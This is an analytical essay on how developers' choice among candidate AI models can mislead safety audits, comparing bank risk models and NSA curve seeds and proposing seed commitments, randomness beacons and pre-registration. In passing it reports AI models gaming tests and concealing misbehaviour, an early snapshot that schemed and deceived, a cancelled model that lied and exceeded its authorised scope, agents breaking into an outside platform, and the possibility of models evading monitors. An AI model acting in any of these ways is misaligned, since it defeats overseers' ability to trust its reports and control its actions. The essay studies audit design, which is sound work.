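Back-testing is also better at catching persistent understatement than brief understatement. If daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, understating VaR by 20% raises the chance of an exception from 1% to about 3.1% a day. A bank that does this for a full year of 250 trading days has about an 11% chance of having four or fewer exceptions. If it does so for only one quarter, when capital is short, the chance is about two in three. An honest bank will exceed four exceptions in about 11% of years, so supervisors can't treat every failure as evidence of manipulation.

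Supervisors can also give several banks the same portfolio and compare the risk each bank's model reports, as European Union supervisors do every year. A bank with an unusually low figure has to explain it. Behn and colleagues made a similar comparison with real borrowers, and also found less understatement for the few companies with public credit ratings, perhaps because supervisors could check the banks' estimates against the ratings. But a shared portfolio won't reveal leniency common to all the banks, and it could miss banks that skew the inputs only for their own customers. AI regulators could similarly ask several developers to run their safety tests on the same language model to see whose tests are the most lenient.

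The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms limit what a bank can gain from its own models by setting an output floor, which stops total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach. A bank whose models would halve that figure can save only 27.5%, but smaller savings are unaffected. In the German sample, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under internal models and 61.6% for the same banks' loans under the standard approach. The first is about 80% of the second, so a bank with these averages would be above the floor despite understating its risk.

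A floor also reduces the reward for holding loans that really are safe. When the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, replacing risky loans with safer ones in the same standard category doesn't reduce the capital it must hold. A comparable rule for AI would require certain safeguards no matter how well a model scored in its audit. Developers would gain less from choosing the candidate model that scored best, but they would also have less reason to build a safer one.

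### Outcomes that may never be observed

All the evidence that banks understated risk depends on outcomes that could be counted. Trading models make a forecast every day, and borrowers eventually repay or default. Even with loans, understatement is hard to detect when defaults are rare. Among 100 borrowers with a true default rate of 0.53%, there is a 59% chance that none defaults in a given year, so a bank that estimated 0.06% would usually look right.

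Developers can count some failures of language models in the same way, for example by checking a sample of ordinary conversations for harmful requests that the model carried out. This count is less reliable than a list of defaults because somebody has to recognise each failure. For much rarer harms, there may be no cases to count. After 300,000 independent uses without a particular harm, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in 100,000 uses, and a model that millions of people use could still cause it often. Waiting for a catastrophe to happen would defeat the purpose of the audit.

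A good record may also come from conditions that don't last. The banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had only about a seventh of the expected exceptions in the quiet years from 2002 to 2006, but almost two and a half times the expected number during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009.

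## Safety assessments of frontier models in 2026: which model is examined

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, need no regulatory approval before release in the United States or the European Union, whereas bank supervisors must approve a risk model before a bank uses it to set its capital. Outside assessors mostly examine frontier models by agreement with the developer, who decides which versions the assessors see. To detect selection, an assessor would need to know how many training runs the developer made, which candidate models it rejected, and how it chose among them. Some of the terms that OpenAI's assessors published in 2026 give access to part of this information, but none guarantees access to all of it.

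### The final checkpoint and earlier ones

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo, a lab that tests models for deception, adds that no final-checkpoint test could have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Selection is a fourth reason, since the developer has already chosen which model to release by the time a final checkpoint exists.

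In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that is a good example of such a test. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list of what METR received includes no rejected candidates and no account of how OpenAI arrived at the final checkpoint. METR also used the model through an API, so it had to trust that OpenAI would give customers the same weights.

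METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer reporting on its own model could have published only the figure that suited it.

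METR mainly tested what the model could do, and did less to check whether it was misaligned. METR knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI had shared that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such overt faults would probably also catch worse ones. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

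Selection could have the same effect even if no model learns anything, because it can favour candidates whose misbehaviour the monitors miss. It can also favour candidates that a judge model scores wrongly. An assessor who sees only the chosen model can't tell whether it misbehaves less or escapes detection. An assessor who also had the rejected candidates could at least check whether the chosen model differs from them in ways the monitors don't measure. METR says that ruling out evasion requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

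Under the terms of the evaluation, METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But it points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

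Some assessors do get earlier versions. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (*Scheming research*). Such comparisons can reveal a fault that appears or disappears late in training. They don't necessarily reveal selection, because an early checkpoint may come from the same run as the released model, and the developer decides which checkpoints to share.

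For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This leaves a company less room for selection than when it submits a model itself, because it can't wait until it has a well-behaved candidate. But the company still has to say which of its models are the most capable, and if several are about equally capable, it can choose the one that behaves best.

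### How developers choose among checkpoints

Developers usually publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is unusually clear about which versions the company tested. Anthropic measured dangerous capabilities in six snapshots of the model: an early one, two trained to help without refusing, two release candidates, and the released model. Some snapshots did better on tests related to weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic based its final assessment on the scores from all six snapshots.

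This rule works against selection because a developer can't use a low score from one snapshot to hide a high score from another. A developer could apply the same rule to misbehaviour by reporting the worst rate among its candidates alongside the released model's rate. The worst rate would often misdescribe the released model, since later training is meant to remove faults. But an auditor who saw a large gap between the two rates would know that the released model's behaviour depends heavily on choices made late in development.

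A few months later, Anthropic did publish an outside assessor's bad result for an early version of a model. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Apollo found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this to a fault that made the snapshot too willing to follow harmful instructions, and worked to correct it. Anthropic did not ask Apollo to repeat the assessment on a later snapshot, but its own most comparable tests showed far less deception in later versions than in the early candidates.

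A reader of that card can see that an earlier version failed and why Anthropic thought the later one was better. But the independent result, from Apollo, is for a version Anthropic didn't release, and the reassuring result for the released model is Anthropic's own. A repeat by Apollo would have been stronger evidence, particularly with new test scenarios that could not have influenced the intervening training.

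Safety concerns don't always decide which candidate a company releases. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The update did well in offline tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it trusted the positive results. It withdrew the update within days.

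### What the public doesn't see

An assessor who sees non-public evidence can reach a different view from one who reads only the published documents. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

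METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The withheld examples changed METR's view of the monitoring but not its overall conclusion. The monitoring matters for selection because a developer comparing candidate models must measure their behaviour reliably. If its monitors miss many incidents, it can choose the wrong candidate in good faith. The review did not test whether Anthropic had selected a model that looked safe, and gives no reason to think so.

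### Four groups of assessors inside OpenAI

Assessors could learn more about selection by working inside the company. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a dangerous fault, but the assessor then needs to test the corrected model with new questions, because a fix can remove the reported symptom without removing its cause.

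On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The last column of the table is an inference from these terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | What it could reveal about selection |
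|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, with related training data and records of changes to training | Repeated attempts, if they appear in the records OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Choices among that run's checkpoints, but not among different runs |
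| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and past transcripts | Differences between released and internal models, though it can't publish results on the latter |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Faults in a run, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's pilot probably offers the best view of a single run. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can do its own experiments, so it could check whether misbehaviour was more common at checkpoints OpenAI didn't use. But if OpenAI made three runs and kept one, METR would have access only to the agreed run.

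Transluce's pilot, due to start in early December and last six weeks, may involve a model that OpenAI decided not to release. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. If an internal model behaved much worse than a released one, only the committee would learn of it, not the public. Transluce can also ask for more access, and it plans to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. An assessor that asked for the rejected candidates and didn't get them could therefore say so publicly.

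Assessors can also learn about rejected candidates by talking to staff, especially if nobody wrote down why the company dropped them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

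Apollo also can't easily publish what it learns in conversation, because it can use the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that the released model was the fifth attempt. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no records of the other four, Apollo can't report that there were five attempts, only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

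### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of their pilot. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as Apollo's whole assignment, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said discussions were continuing and that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence them.

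The two statements don't fully contradict each other. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so OpenAI may have meant to start with a narrow scope and widen it. OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, without saying how many or who would judge what was relevant. But it also described an assessment of training, testing and internal use, which is much broader than part of one model's training. Apollo had said even before the dispute that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

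The scope matters because of the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. The first is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions or safeguards. Another is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, but supporting it requires looking almost everywhere a counterexample could be. If training has ten parts and one of them rewards subversion, an assessor who sees one part chosen at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo did not have enough access to assess the claims.

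A developer that knew which part was faulty could also offer a different one for review, which would select the evidence without changing the model. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI chose the scope for this reason, and developers have ordinary reasons to restrict access, such as security and trade secrets. Apollo could guard against such selection by choosing the part itself or drawing it at random from a complete list of the training stages.

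### GPT-6.1 Astra, a candidate that failed

The public rarely hears about a candidate that a developer rejects. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Because OpenAI confirmed the decision after a press report, it isn't clear whether the company would otherwise have announced it.

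Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its actions. An auditor would also want to know the scores, the pass mark, whether OpenAI set that mark before seeing the results, and how many other versions OpenAI had tested.

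Nothing in this account suggests manipulation. OpenAI gave up a release because of its own safety results rather than hide a fault. The model is also not a clear case of multiplicity. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. OpenAI was therefore rejecting a probably more capable model, which is a bigger sacrifice than choosing between two equally capable ones.

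By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can infer from the version number only that it came later. It could be GPT-6.1 with further training, the same base model with new post-training, or a newly pretrained model. Further training might have removed the tendency to deceive, or might have taught the model to deceive only when the two evaluations would not detect it. If the model was newly pretrained, the earlier failure would be less informative about it.

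The invented audit from the background, which catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, shows how much the relationship matters. Suppose again that one training recipe in ten always produces faulty models and the others never do. An auditor who knows only that a model passed should put the chance of a fault at 2.3%. If the auditor also learns that an earlier model from the same recipe failed, the chance rises to 27%:

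(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.27

If the developer trains the second model with a new, unrelated recipe, the chance remains 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the audit's mistakes on the two models are independent, and it doesn't estimate how likely GPT-6.2 is to have a fault. It shows why an auditor needs to know both that a candidate failed and what the developer changed afterwards.

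### What the rules require

Laws could make such information available without a press leak or a private agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are the most detailed current rules on the points that matter for selection. Developers can voluntarily follow the code, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models.

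| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the developer assesses | The developer decides under its own framework, and reports when it releases a model | The model it is placing on the market, with lighter tests during development |
| Failed candidates | No general duty to report them | No general duty to report them |
| Identical audited and deployed weights | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
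| What triggers another assessment or report | A new report for a substantially modified model | A material change that undermines the safety case, with report updates normally every six months for the most capable models |

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third parties were involved, so a company could truthfully report that nobody outside had tested the model. The company's framework must also explain how it decides that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. A developer that retrains a model with a new seed could therefore largely decide for itself whether the result is a new model that needs a report.

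Two parts of the Californian law can apply to a model that never goes on sale. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But deception doesn't count if it occurs only in an evaluation designed to bring it out, and a developer that rejects candidate models will usually have found their faults in such evaluations.

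The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could violate it by testing one model, releasing another and claiming they were the same. Accurately reporting the chosen candidate's results but leaving out those of the other nineteen probably wouldn't violate it, though a court might find the omission misleading if the developer knew the result was largely luck.

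The EU code generally requires independent outside evaluation as well as internal tests. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they developed the model and describe the versions in use, but they don't have to list the candidates they rejected. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models and evaluate the models itself. It can also demand information from developers, so it could ask how many candidates there were, which the code doesn't require them to report.

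New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The state would not learn from either duty alone how many candidate models a developer trained or why it chose one of them.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so there is no experience with them yet. They will take place whether or not the developer releases a model that year. An auditor who examines a year of a company's work is more likely to find failed candidates than one who receives a single checkpoint, provided the audit covers training records as well as the company's policies. But an annual audit can come too late. If a company releases a new model every two months,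 most models will have been in use for some time before an auditor examines how the company chose them.

In the United States, the quickest change may come from voluntary commitments. Leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The announced deadlines leave open which model the auditors will examine, whether they will be told about failed candidate models, whether the deployed weights must match the audited ones, and when a model must be audited again.

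According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the Accord. He finds that plausible but notes that they fall short of Altman's separate promise in September. If the Accord's audits follow pilots like these, each company will negotiate its auditors' access. The new standards could instead entitle every auditor to see a complete list of training runs and choose which ones to examine. Neither the Californian law nor the EU code requires a developer to record in advance how it will choose among its candidate models, and neither do any of the 54 rules for other fields that Chou and colleagues reviewed.

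## Disclosing or fixing the random seed

The simplest rule about how developers choose among candidate models would cover only the random seed. No seed is better than another in principle, so a developer has no good reason to choose one by its results, and recording it takes almost no effort. A developer could publish the seed with the finished model, commit to it before training, or take it from a public source of random numbers that nobody controls.

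### Publishing the seed afterwards

If a developer publishes the seed along with the code and data, an auditor can rerun the training and check that it produces the submitted model. But the model would pass this check whether the developer had tried one seed or twenty.

Many programmers use 0 or 42 as the seed out of habit, so an unusual seed such as 48,113 might make an auditor curious. A regulator could therefore require a conventional seed. Cryptographers have argued for decades about a very similar rule, and their experience suggests that a developer would still have many options to search through for a model that passes.

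### Seeds from the NSA

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web's traffic. Its users agree on a curve, defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a large prime. Some curves are easy to break, so it matters who picks b. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of curves, each with a number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them.

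Anyone can check a curve against its seed. A hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random, converts the seed into a number c, and the curve's coefficient b must satisfy b²c = −27 modulo the prime. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, so the NSA could not have started from a weak curve and worked out a seed for it. But it could have tried one seed after another until one produced a weak curve. Similarly, an auditor who reruns a model's training can confirm that the seed produces the model, but can't rule out that the developer tried many seeds and picked this one.

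*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) is a mock guide for a saboteur that shows how little computing such a search takes. As a stand-in for a secret weakness, Bernstein and colleagues looked for curves in which b starts with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, a property of one curve in 4.3 billion. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, trying about seven billion seeds a second, found one within seven hours that also passed the public security tests. A saboteur would publish its seed and pretend that it was the first random one to pass. Bernstein and colleagues used a newer hash function than NIST's, which made the search faster and was easy to justify as more secure.

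As early as 1999, the cryptographer M. Scott complained about the unexplained seeds and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Natural-looking choices

A German consortium, Brainpool, tried to remove the doubt by taking its seeds from the digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". But somebody still has to choose the constant, the hash function, and what to try next when a candidate fails the security tests. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations of Brainpool's procedure produce millions of curves, enough to target a weakness that affects one curve in a million. To demonstrate this, they used a program simpler than Brainpool's to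 generate a curve from cos(1) with the digits BADA55 in one of its coefficients.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that Brainpool's published procedure does not produce any of Brainpool's own curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document describes a slightly different procedure that does. They found no earlier mention of the discrepancy, which suggests that few people, if any, had tried to verify the curves. Auditors who receive a seed but never rerun the training would also miss a discrepancy like this.

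A rule that every developer must use seed 42 would have the same weakness as Brainpool's, because the developer also writes the program that uses the seed. If the program shuffles the data before it sets the initial weights, it will generally produce a different model than if it does these steps in the opposite order, and an auditor would find either order reasonable.

### The answer after 26 years

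In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had worked out where the NSA's seeds came from. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this with a separate program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd in a sequence that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

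This leaves little room for a backdoor in the curves, which most practitioners already trusted. Somebody free to start the generator at any second in 1997 or 1998 and then take any of the first 16 usable seeds would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The technique that critics described in 2017 needed 70 bits. Somebody with 30 bits could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million, but Valsorda is convinced by the argument that cryptanalysts would probably have discovered such a common weakness by now.

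Valsorda's program accepts roughly twice as many seeds as the NSA published. For P-256, it accepts the 876th seed in the sequence as well as the 1,842nd, which the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA passed over the earlier one. Valsorda suggests that a bug in the 1997 software may have caused it to reject some good seeds.

The seeds now look innocent, so an unexplained seed is poor evidence of manipulation. But the NSA could not have proved its innocence. The proof came 26 years after publication, and only because the engineers had used a generator so weak that a computer could try every second in a two-year period, about 63 million in all. If the engineers had rolled dice, nobody could have shown that they hadn't searched for a favorable seed.

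The best account had been that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, hashed a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise and later forgot the wording. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) describes how doubts grew once nobody could remember what the engineers had done. A developer asked years later how it picked a seed could also give a sincere but wrong answer. If the engineers had published a dated description of their procedure before running it, they would have prevented most of the argument.

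The reassuring figure of 30 bits doesn't apply to AI, because a developer may need only a fairly common kind of model, whereas a saboteur of cryptography needs a very rare curve. In the background section's hypothetical audit, one training run in 50 produces a model that has the hidden fault and passes. Suppose a rule required developers to seed training with its start time, and a developer could choose any second within one minute. If it trained a model with each of the 60 possible seeds, it would have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of finding at least one faulty model that passes.

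### Committing to a seed, or letting nobody choose it

A cryptographic commitment lets somebody fix a choice now and reveal it later. Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) compare a hash to a fingerprint in *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science*, because a fingerprint is easy to check against a known person but doesn't identify an unknown one. The developer picks a seed n and a long random number r, and publishes only the hash of the two together. After training, it reveals n and r, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. The number r is necessary because there are so few possible seeds that someone could otherwise find n by hashing each one. Trying all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds would take about 25 seconds at the speed of one of the graphics cards in the BADA55 search.

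A seed doesn't usually need to be secret, so a developer could announce it before training. Commitments are more useful for code and data, which a developer may want to fix without showing them to competitors.

With either method, the auditor learns that the developer had chosen the seed by a certain date. But the developer may have trained twenty models before that date and committed to the seed of the best one. It may also have made twenty commitments and revealed only one. Stern and colleagues call this second practice rerandomisation and illustrate it with a lottery. An organiser films the draw for later broadcast, dislikes the result, then films another genuinely random draw and broadcasts it as if it were the first.

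A filmed lottery of this kind would fail the standard of procedural regularity developed by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of their work, defines it as making decisions by a rule announced in advance and applied consistently in all cases. A dated commitment can show that the rule came first. To show that the developer applied it in all cases, an auditor also has to know about the draws the developer threw away.

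Public randomness prevents the developer from trying many seeds before committing to one. A randomness beacon publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, which for drand's quicknet is every three seconds. A network of operators produces each quicknet value jointly, and nobody can predict or control it unless enough of them collude. The developer would first register fingerprints of its code and data, and a beacon value published afterwards would set the seed. This order is essential because a developer who could still change the code after seeing the value could search over versions of the code instead.

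A developer and an auditor can also choose a random seed without a beacon. In a protocol that Stern and colleagues describe, each party picks a whole number from 0 to m − 1, and the result is the remainder when the sum is divided by m. The result is random even if only one party picks at random and independently of the other. Both must commit to their numbers before revealing them. Otherwise, with m = 12, a developer who wants a 5 and sees that the auditor has picked 3 could pick 2. This protocol would suit a confidential audit, because the parties need not publish anything.

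### Abandoned draws

Even with a beacon, a developer can register a run, train the model, dislike the result, and register another run. Nobody has tampered with any of the seeds, but the developer has chosen which one to keep. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, analyse the same trick for samples of data. If a single draw exposes a fault with probability P, the chance that at least one of g independent draws misses it is

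1 − P^g

In one example, an auditor checks a random 100 items from a set of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. The sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the owner of the data can secretly draw five samples and show the best one, that chance rises to 88%.

The same reasoning applies to seeds. In the hypothetical audit, five hidden attempts would raise the chance of getting a faulty model that passes from 2% to about 10%, so a randomness beacon helps only if someone counts the attempts.

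Karamuk and colleagues propose that the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance. Independent servers accept only one commitment under each name. After the draw, the auditor checks the servers' records directly, so the data owner can't hide a bad draw by claiming that a server failed to respond. An owner who abandons the draw fails the audit, as does an honest owner whose submission was lost through a technical fault.

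That strictness is tolerable when a draw takes seconds, but large training runs can last for weeks and sometimes crash. If every crash meant a failed audit, honest developers would be penalized, but if crashes were excused, any developer could discard an unwanted result by claiming that the run crashed. A workable rule would probably let developers restart but require them to report each abandoned run and the reason. The auditor must also know who is registering and restrict who may take part, because anyone can create new signing keys for free and a company could otherwise register its second attempt under a different identity.

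### What a fixed seed leaves open in training

A seed rule depends on the seed determining the model. It often does for small credit models, but when Chang and colleagues reran pretraining with the same seed, they got noticeably different language models. A developer could therefore train with the assigned seed several times and keep the model it likes best. It could also use another seed and claim to have used the assigned one. The auditor would have trouble refuting this, because even an honest developer's model wouldn't match the auditor's rerun.

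A rule that covers only part of what the seed controls would achieve even less. Chang and colleagues also trained models that shared either their starting weights or their data order, but not both. After post-training, these models were no more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models that shared only the data. The corrected correlation was 0.822 for both groups that shared one, and 0.823 for the group that shared neither. This comparison used only one data recipe and models with one billion parameters.

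The developer can also still vary everything other than the seed. With three mixtures of training data, three learning rates and five checkpoints from each run, it has 45 candidate models. Many are closely related, but the developer can truthfully say that each one used seed 42. The choice of data can matter more than the seed, as it did when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples. To restrict these choices, a developer would have to register the whole search.

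The evidence supports a modest rule under which developers of small models, and those who post-train an existing base model, record the seed before each run and give it to the auditor afterwards. The auditor could then check that the stated code and data produce the submitted model, or one very close to it. The seed is still worth recording when pretraining large models, but a rerun would be expensive and would prove little. In either case, an auditor should not accept a published seed as evidence that the developer trained only one model.

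### Drawing the test data at random

Random draws are easier to enforce for audit data than for training. A developer that wants to keep its records private may offer an auditor a sample, and the auditor can't tell whether the developer picked the most flattering items. Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry for this problem. The data owner first hashes each item together with a secret random number, called a salt, and signs the list of hashes. It sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived and return signed receipts. The beacon value from two rounds after the signing round determines which items the owner must reveal. Anyone can then recompute the selection and check each revealed item against its hash.

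The sample is unbiased as long as any colluding beacon operators are too few to control the beacon's value and at least one of the servers the auditor relies on is honest. Committing to 100,000 items takes only 200 milliseconds on a laptop. In 630 trials, three local servers never disagreed about which beacon value to use for a submission they had accepted. The scheme has not been used in a real audit yet, but its designers plan to use it for a video benchmark whose test cases several institutions keep private.

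The chance that a sample includes a bad item depends on how many bad items there are. An auditor who checks 10% of the items has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is just one. The scheme also cannot show that the list was complete, so a developer who deletes its worst transcripts before computing the hashes will pass every check.

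OpenAI and Apollo could have used a scheme like this in their dispute over which part of a model's training Apollo would examine. A beacon value would have determined the selection from a committed list of training stages, so neither side would have controlled it.

Auditors could also use a beacon to choose test prompts. The developer would first commit to the weights of one model, and a beacon value would then select 400 prompts from the auditor's large secret collection. The developer therefore couldn't pick the candidate that happened to do well on those prompts. In the background's example of twenty identical models that are all slightly too harmful to deserve a pass, the chance of passing would fall from 49% to 3%, provided the developer couldn't try again with another model. If the candidates differ, however, the developer can still compare them on its own prompts before it commits,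 and keep one whose faults the auditor's collection doesn't cover.

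## Registering the search in advance and proving how a model was trained

Fixing the seed or drawing the test prompts at random removes only one of the developer's choices. Pre-registration covers the whole search, because the developer records the planned runs, the tests and the selection rule before any results exist. The plan should be specific enough that an auditor following it would arrive at exactly one model. The table shows an example plan for an invented company that post-trains an existing base model.

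| Item | Example entry | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Two sets of safety examples, three learning rates | Describe any model as the result of an ordinary search |
| Number of runs | Two seeds per combination, 12 runs in all, last checkpoint only | Keep training until a model passes |
| Tests | 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, scored by a named judge model | Report only the tests that went well |
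| Selection rule | Fewest harmful requests carried out, among models within 1% of the best coding score | Choose by an unstated criterion, such as revenue |
| Abandoned runs | Restart after a crash; report every stopped run, the reason and its last test results | Pass off an unwanted model as a crash |

Developers can still search under registration, but the auditor knows how many candidates they tried and can allow for luck. In the example from the background section, twenty identical candidates each carry out 5% of harmful requests, and a model passes with at most 12 violations in 400 prompts. The chance that at least one candidate passes is 49%. An auditor who knows there were twenty can lower the limit to seven violations, which cuts that chance to 3% or less. However, a good model with a true rate of 2% would then fail more than half the time. Testing on more prompts would reduce both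 kinds of error.

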